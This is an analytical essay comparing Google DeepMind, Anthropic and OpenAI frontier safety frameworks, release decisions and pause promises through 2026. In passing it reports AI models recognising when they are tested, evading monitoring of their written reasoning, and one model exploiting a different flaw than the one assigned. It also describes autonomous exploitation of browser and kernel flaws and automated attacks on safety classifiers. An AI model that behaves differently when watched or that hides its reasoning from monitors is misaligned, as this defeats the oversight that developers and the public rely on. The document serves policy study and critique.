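| Critical level for misuse reached | Needs adequate security | Needs adequate security | Also needs misuse safeguards, supported by a safety case |
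| Critical level for AI research reached | Needs adequate security | Needs adequate security; high-risk uses also need further safeguards and a safety case | Also needs further safeguards and a safety case |

A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. High-risk internal uses include building Google's own security systems and automating AI research.

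So Google's rules allow it to release a model inside the buffer. Google has moved the halt from the alert threshold to the critical level. The halt is implicit in its rules, under which further development is not acceptable if a model above that level lacks adequate security. By then, a thief may already have had a chance to steal a dangerous model. Google DeepMind (2025) partly answers this concern by saying that it continues to apply safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. This may well be true, but it describes a practice and does not make the safeguards a condition of release.

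The conditions at the critical level also depend on what competitors do. Google may accept security that matches what other developers use for similar models. It may also consider a release less risky if a comparable public model has few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since blocking an answer achieves little when users can get it from another model. If every developer reasons this way, however, they will all judge their safeguards against those of the least protected model.

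In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards before external release, but not a safety case. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, this gives Google an earlier threshold that requires safeguards. Google set no such level for cyberattacks.

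The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own situation. Google used almost the same definition for a critical level in 2025, but it described its misalignment levels in version 3.0 as illustrative and attached no conditions for acceptable risk to them. Although tracked is a lower tier than critical, the definition now triggers regular risk assessments, and Google must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. Google removed a second, higher level for models that could evade oversight even when Google monitored their written reasoning. In 2025 it had left the safeguards for that level to future research.

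### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model released before its safety report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, about seven weeks after version 2.0, and promoted it as its most capable model. It did not publish a safety report at the same time. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google then published a six-page model card, which at least one AI governance expert criticised for its "meager" information about safety tests. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model family fully available.

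Version 2.0 of Google's framework similarly required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google could therefore release a preview to a great many people before that requirement applied. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, reports that Google tested the model in-house for cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour and concluded that it had not crossed the critical levels in either area. No safety case was therefore needed for those areas. But while people were already using the model, outsiders had no report from which to judge that conclusion or learn how close the model had come to those levels.

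### Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro: two models past the same alert

Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that Google examined how far the model could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks if someone built it into a larger AI system. The model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

Three months later, Google reported the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It judged that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still short of the critical level, according to the passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. It added that it would "continue to deploy mitigations in this domain". Google released the model broadly while it was inside the buffer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists seven distribution channels, including the Gemini app and Google's cloud service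 and programming interface.

That decision has a good defence. Google's continued work on cyber safeguards suggests that it starts preparing at the alert threshold and would stop releases at the critical level, so customers keep a useful model in the meantime.

Each alert threshold gives only one warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than a model that had already reached the threshold, so it was closer to the critical level, but the threshold could not show how much closer. Google could address this by adding alert thresholds nearer the critical level. Version 3.1 of its framework describes response plans as a reaction to a "new" alert threshold, so a successor that passes only the old one may not require a new plan, even if it is much closer to the critical level.

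### Gemini 4 Argon: limited access first

Google reported warning signs in three areas for Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, or the tracked level for stealth. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards Google added.

This wording leaves the model's status unclear. An alert is supposed to detect that a model is approaching a critical level, but thezvi understood the summary to mean that Argon had potentially crossed important thresholds. The difference matters because Google's conditions for release apply to a model that its assessment finds to have reached a level. Anthropic's 2024 rule instead treated a model as over a threshold unless staff could make the case that it was not. Google has no such general rule, although its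 stealth level applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control.

Google acted more cautiously than an alert alone required. From 30 September 2026 it gave Argon to selected cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme while it took part in the US government's voluntary process for access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* quotes Google's plan to "iterate on guardrails" before offering the model to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible". Google wanted stronger protection against misuse and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), better monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and more secure test environments.

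The defenders and Google's internal teams received a version without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google's reason was that guardrails would hinder Argon's ability to find, validate and patch serious software flaws. Google's framework allows this because it requires misuse safeguards only for external releases, and Google may judge a small, private release to be much less risky than a public one. Safety then depends mostly on choosing trustworthy partners and protecting the model from theft.

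The period of limited access served as a short, improvised buffer. By the time Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon was available in the Gemini app and in Google's AI search mode, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Google dated Argon's launch to two weeks before that announcement. It claimed that Carbon beat rival models at cybersecurity by fairly wide margins, and it again gave access first to selected cyber defence companies.

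Argon's tests also raise doubts about how much warning future tests will give. According to thezvi's summary, the model recognises when it is being tested far more often than earlier models did, and it is unclear how much this affects its results. It can also often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks. Google considers this monitoring one of its most effective techniques, and avoids training models directly against the monitors so that the models don't learn to hide their reasoning.

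### Google as its own judge

Google chooses the critical levels, sets the alerts below them, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed. It concedes in version 3.1 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, makes the final decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

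The levels have also become harder for an outsider to apply. Under the February 2025 definition, a model reached the main cyber level if it cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten. By April 2026, it had to provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The newer definition is closer to what Google cares about, because cheaper attacks do not always cause more damage. But two experts could measure the same fall in costs and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

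Google has responded to calls for openness mainly by publishing more. Argon's model card is 14 pages long and its safety report is 217, compared with the six pages that first accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The report also covers Google's own use of AI in research. Google found that AI had not significantly sped up the research process as a whole, although models were automating parts of it.

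Even so, thezvi found many of the scores impossible to interpret and objected that Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. thezvi accepted that the major developers' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but was more concerned that they increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgement. According to thezvi, this works only if the people in charge take safety seriously, and "no one is willing to commit to anything".

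In 2024, Google was considering whether to notify outside bodies as soon as a model set off a warning. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google says only that it "aims" to inform governments once a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A model inside the buffer has not reached a critical level, so the framework does not assure governments that they will hear about an alert while there is still time to prepare.

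## Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had released Claude Opus 4, with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had begun with a public commitment, first made in 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits this commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but withdrew its promise that it would stop and build stronger ones whatever its competitors did.

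Anthropic removed other parts of the old policy at the same time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers without explaining why. It also dropped cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the policy no longer includes effective-compute checkpoints or requires a model to clear any fixed hurdle before release.

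### One plan for the company and another for the industry

Anthropic now lists four dangerous abilities and sets two kinds of measures beside each. It plans to take one set of measures regardless of what other companies do. The other set is what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. This is the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in shortened form:

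| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; study the most worrying routes and advise policymakers | The same argument, covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers; probably security level 4 on RAND's scale |
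| Sabotage by a misaligned AI system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access | Publish the system's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the level of risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of large, top research teams | Research into extreme security, close monitoring of its own AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and reviewed reports | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, the developer's own staff and the AI itself; probably security level 4 |

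Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't say this about new weapons or automated research, and thezvi infers that it doesn't expect to meet those recommendations. That seems right, because both call for security level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's old policy required the company to meet this standard, under the name ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic now recommends it to all developers but doesn't promise to meet it.

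The company has also changed its threshold for new weapons. In February a model reached it only if the potential damage was "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough. Anthropic also described the required ability more exactly: the model must let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates do work that, with the AI of 2023, would have required one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Judged by damage alone, a model will now cross this threshold sooner, but crossing it no longer obliges Anthropic to have protection against states.

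### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic thought its old policy had helped get safety work done. Staff had built better classifiers because the company could not release certain models without them. To keep this "forcing function" under the new policy, Anthropic introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic reports its own progress on the goals and says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it can't meet it.

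By 19 October 2026, Anthropic's record on its goals was mixed. It had built an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with the bug bounties it ran from April to September. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic met this goal more than two months early.

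Anthropic's research into extreme security went more slowly. The company postponed the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. By October it had prototypes of isolated computing environments but had not focused on the physical security they would need. Anthropic also retired a goal about keeping its models in line with their published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, while it considers which alignment goals are useful.

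Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The general upgrade of its security is not among the main goals it expects to have met by then. The target for that upgrade is 1 July 2027, and even then Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. If the early date is right, the upgrade will be several months late, leaving no buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required a pause in that case, but the Roadmap does not.

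### Risk Reports

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, describes the safeguards, estimates the remaining danger, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must say when it thinks a risk is high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small because of competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors in deciding to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

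Critics can dispute these reports in more detail than a statement that a model is below a threshold. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misaligned models has eight separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. An outsider who doubts the conclusion can say which claim is weak. METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

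However, a Risk Report cannot stop a release. Thezvi reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sees this as an advantage because people write more honestly when their findings don't block anything. That is plausible, but a report that can't stop a release is a poor substitute for a buffer. Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a riskier model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish one, and someone could steal the model in that time.

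Anthropic has since narrowed which internal models it must report on. Version 3.0 covered models that posed significant additional risk in any of the four areas. By version 3.4, only additional risks from misalignment or automated research counted. The company therefore does not have to report on an unreleased model whose only new danger is that it is better at designing weapons, although theft of that model could be catastrophic.

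Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. In April it gave the Trust the power to request reviews and to veto the choice of reviewers. In July, however, it limited the complete text to a group of at least 200 employees, when previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework" until independent reviewers are established, and suggest that it could help by promising to work with them.

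### Promises that depend on competitors

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. They apply to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic calls "highly capable."

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
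| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, for models of any ability | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
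| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation. thezvi noticed the omission and called that situation the most likely. It is also what worries people most about a race, because each developer can cite the other's haste as a reason to continue.

Anthropic's promise to delay covers only automated research, so it does not apply to a model that can help create new biological weapons but cannot yet do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Even if Anthropic were a year ahead of everyone else, it could release such a model with its existing level of protection.

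Anthropic's policy also now lets the company go ahead when it is unsure. Under the 2024 rule, it had to add safeguards if staff could not rule out that a model was over a threshold. The promises to delay now take effect only on clear or strong evidence about what competitors have, which competitors tend to keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

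After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic said this had been true all along. Because the wording permits a pause but doesn't commit Anthropic to one, competitors deciding whether to slow down can't rely on it as they could on a promise.

### What is left of the buffer

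Anthropic no longer requires either form of buffer. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will show when a model has passed a threshold, or about the safeguards the model will then need. It replaces numbered levels with descriptions of what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments, ideally under national regulation and until then through auditors or standards organisations. As thezvi points out, for now Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong.

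Anthropic made the change partly because the quick biology tests no longer produced clear results, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large laboratory trial to get a clearer result, but that was ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available by the time they end.

A developer in this position can still treat doubt as a reason for caution, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. That was practical at ASL-3, but at the next level the same rule would have required security that Anthropic thought it might not be able to build without help from governments. As an example, it cited RAND's view that security level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard Anthropic needed next was roughly level 4.

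Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intention. It deserves credit for not doing so. But it had been putting off defining ASL-4 since 2023, and without a definition nobody outside the company could judge how far out of reach the standard was.

The recommendations on sabotage keep part of the old idea. Anthropic suggests that developers start making a safety argument when sabotage is merely plausible. At first they may need to show only that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. As this becomes harder to show, they would add monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence about its tendencies. A developer that followed this advice would have some experience making such arguments before much depended on them.

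Anthropic says there may be a case for "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research, each with a milder form of the same safeguards. These would effectively be buffers. Version 3.0 already included this remark, but four revisions later Anthropic had still not added such a threshold.

thezvi wanted one somewhere between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and the existing threshold, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Asked how much Opus 4.6 would have sped up past progress, the model itself estimated about 9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro about 30 percent. Anthropic could, for example, require part of its security programme to be finished once AI had sped up progress by half. The threefold gap between the two estimates suggests that this would be hard to measure too. A mistake would cost less, though, because crossing the line would oblige the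 company to speed up its preparations and not to stop work.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies the withdrawal as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argues that all advanced models together create the danger to the world, so a developer that stops removes only its own share. If less careful rivals then take the lead, the developer that stopped also has less influence on the industry and less capable models for its safety research.

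One executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without action by regulators. Anthropic had hoped for such action when it wrote its first policy, expecting governments to see the danger and help by the time the highest levels came into force. Instead, it found that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

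Williams and Freund also report an argument about honesty inside the company. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause or very expensive security, staff have a reason not to declare it. The public then gets a misleadingly reassuring picture. Anthropic could barely rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold, but decided that it had not. That decision shows how this could happen, although nothing suggests that staff acted in bad faith.

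Version 3.0 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Declaring a model "highly capable" can still trigger an outside review and the promises to delay, so Anthropic still has a reason to avoid declaring it. The incentive is weaker for the other thresholds because crossing them has fewer consequences.

### Short pauses and long ones

The strength of the collective action argument depends on the length of the pause and the size of the developer's lead. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reported what Amodei said in November 2026 while explaining a delay of about six weeks at Anthropic. He said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

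Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by three months. A six-week pause would halve that lead. Pausing for two years to finish a security programme would put the developer 21 months behind the rival, and probably behind several Chinese developers as well. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is convincing for a two-year pause, and it had good reason to avoid an open-ended promise that might require one.

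The argument is weak for the six-week pause, because the developer is still ahead afterwards. Even a developer that started level with its rival would be only six weeks behind, and its researchers could keep studying the models they had. It would lose sales and some prestige, but little of its ability to do safety research. Three such pauses would add up to more than four months, which is a reason to limit the total, but a developer can do that and still promise some pauses.

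The effect of a pause also depends on what the developer halts. Anthropic's argument is about pausing development. A company that delays only a general release can continue its research, and its staff can use the unreleased model, so the least careful rival does not gain a technical lead simply because customers have to wait. A long delay would still hurt the company, because it needs the lost revenue to pay for its next model. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

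When the missing safeguard is security, concern about losing the lead can be a reason to pause. If a developer trains its best model without adequate protection and a rival steals the weights, the rival catches up at once. A developer that wants careful developers to stay ahead should therefore be willing to give up some weeks of its lead to improve its security.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a pause would not affect anyone else. Williams and Freund think it could, because a company that gives up money to stop sends a credible signal that the risks are serious. This might push governments or competitors towards the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. They think a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would get much less attention. Anthropic would presumably answer that it lacks the clear evidence to persuade anyone.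 That is a real difficulty, but a company's willingness to give up a lot of money is evidence that it believes the risks are serious.

So the argument rules out a promise to pause for as long as necessary, but not smaller promises. Anthropic could have promised to delay a release for up to two months while it finished missing safeguards, and to explain itself publicly if it then went ahead without them. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that Anthropic could keep alone, such as minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, and board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability.

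None of this explains why Anthropic also gave up early tests and definitions, which a company can write without slowing down. For those, Anthropic relied on its other argument, that nobody knows enough to write them well.

### Broken promises

In the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on. He accepts that the company may have been right to abandon them, but thinks it must still lose trust for doing so, because a promise that can be broken without consequences is useless to people deciding whether to support a company or work for it. He also thinks the broken promises will make it harder for developers and governments to coordinate later.

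Anthropic's defenders point to the old policy's escape clause, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor reached a threshold. thezvi replies that the clause seemed meant for emergencies, when someone else had already created the danger and Anthropic would add little to it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards.

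Williams and Freund describe the same reversal in terms of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies can lead to the same result when all developers know what the others are doing. When they don't, the result depends on the starting point, and Anthropic's new one is less cautious.

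thezvi gives the company credit for its timing. It announced the change before a model forced the issue, which he thinks shows more integrity than quietly editing the policy just before a release. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and thinks that Anthropic should stop scaling. Even Habryka considered the old policy "obviously unworkable" and did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. He thought it should never have published the policy, was right to abandon it, and should be held accountable for doing so.

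Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably as they studied the details. They saw three choices for Anthropic: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last. They admit that the loss of the promise troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their main worry is that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

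Their comparison is fair if Anthropic could only promise a pause with no time limit or promise nothing. But it leaves out a promise to pause for a limited time, which Anthropic could have kept without falling far behind.

Criticism of the withdrawal continued into October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed it among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei replied with a list of steps the company had taken, which, in thezvi's summary, included support for California's AI safety law, very strict filtering of questions about biology, and a delay in releasing Claude Mythos. thezvi agrees that these came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The steps are evidence that the company will sometimes put safety before money without having promised to, but they give outsiders little help in predicting when it will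 do so again.

### How other developers' promises compare

Firm promises to pause were already rare in the industry when Anthropic withdrew its own. In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The graders, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and accompanied each score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

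The graders think a developer should pair each measure of danger with a measure of how well its safeguards work. When the danger reaches a stated level, the safeguards must reach a matching one. If they can't, the developer should commit to pausing development or deployment until they can. Because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly, the graders also want developers to include a safety margin in the thresholds and specify safeguards in advance. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023.

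The twelve companies fell far short of the standard as a whole. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The graders also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
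| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The study discusses the promise to pause under risk analysis and evaluation. A developer that combined the industry's best practices would score less than 40 percent in this category, the lowest such score in any category. In governance, a developer could raise its score a great deal by copying its competitors.

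The graders found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about halting, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. Google, for example, said in 2024 that it "would" put work on hold, but changed this in 2025 to "may involve" a hold. Several companies also measured their risks against those of competitors, and the graders warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The same objection applies to Anthropic's new promises, although Anthropic has at least set out the conditions in a table.

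The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may act more or less cautiously than its framework implies. The graders acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's 34 percent is for the policy that version 3.0 replaced, so it does not show how version 3.0 would compare.

California's SB 53 may now discourage firm promises. A large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write goals and intentions that nobody can prove they have broken. thezvi wondered whether this was why Anthropic insists that its Roadmap goals are not commitments. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which according to Calvin contains nothing binding about the models Anthropic uses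 internally.

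## OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, OpenAI still had a written rule for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, requires the company to stop developing a model at the framework's highest danger level until it has worked out which safeguards such a model needs. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of a new model, Astra, raised the question of whether this rule applied.

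### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's framework defines High and Critical levels of ability for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks on large-scale attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many "hardened" (strongly protected) critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

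| Level and domain | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against harmful action by the model itself | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Nothing specific listed |
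| Critical, all three | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, then keep the risk sufficiently low | As during development | Safeguards that keep the risk sufficiently low |

OpenAI wrote an appendix for High models that lists possible safeguards, ways to measure how well they work, and required security practices. It wrote no such appendix for Critical models.

### A halt until the safeguards are written down

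In its place, OpenAI put an instruction to "halt further development" "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The instruction appears under all three domains, with a trivial difference in wording for cybersecurity. No other developer's framework discussed so far ties a halt so plainly to specifying the next level of safeguards.

Anthropic's 2023 rule required the company to write the next level's tests in advance. OpenAI, by contrast, has no deadline for writing its Critical standard, but it has to stop if a model reaches the Critical level before the standard is written. This gives OpenAI a good reason to write the standard early, as long as it expects to honour the halt.

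To end a halt, OpenAI has to write a safeguards standard and then meet it. The word "specified" alone would require only a finished document, but the framework also says a Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient, however. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about version 2, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". It also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

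OpenAI sets no specific margin below the capability level that triggers the halt. The "indicative thresholds" in its automated tests are scores suggesting that a model may already have reached a level. The company does promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and to add safeguards for models that it forecasts will become Critical. These promises amount to a safety buffer, but OpenAI does not state its size. Testing is a further weakness, because a rule that can stop development needs results during development. OpenAI runs its full set of tests before a deployment and tests a model in mid-training only if its forecasts justify it.

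OpenAI came closer to setting a proper early line for AI self-improvement. It wrote that by the time a model reached High, the company would need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security required for Critical. It set no such expectation for cyberattacks.

Version 1 had also rated models Low or Medium. OpenAI dropped both ratings because they had no operational role in its work. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that the ratings could be called non-functional, but argues that they gave people a scale for thinking about how dangerous each model was. Both points seem right. No safeguard depended on a Medium rating, so OpenAI gave up no protection, but outsiders lost a simple way to see that a model was approaching High.

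OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year.

### Treating models as High before the evidence was in

OpenAI had taken precautions under uncertainty before. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out stronger safeguards and more testing. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Anthropic had used the same reasoning when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

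The evidence in biology was still doubtful a year later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests for High capability, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. One of the three was a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent if its refusals counted as correct. OpenAI counts them as correct to avoid underestimating the model. It treats Astra as High but acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

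OpenAI can easily take this precaution because it already has the High safeguards. If it took the same approach to Critical, it would have to stop development just because it was unsure whether a model had reached that level.

### Four weeks from doubt to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The events that followed took less than a month:

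| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would change the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
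| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its strongest cyber functions restricted |

The new requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Work that met the requirements could continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported that some Astra training and tests met them, while "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

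Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as answering "as long as it takes" when asked, in effect, how long the rest would wait. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computation it covered.

### Was Astra really at the Critical level?

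The best evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel, the core that controls everything else. They told it to break into both. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas, and the model could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, using previously unknown flaws. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Its attack on the kernel succeeded in less than 12 hours.

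The automated tests are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in a browser's software. OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. It still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 serious flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and it found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

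Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

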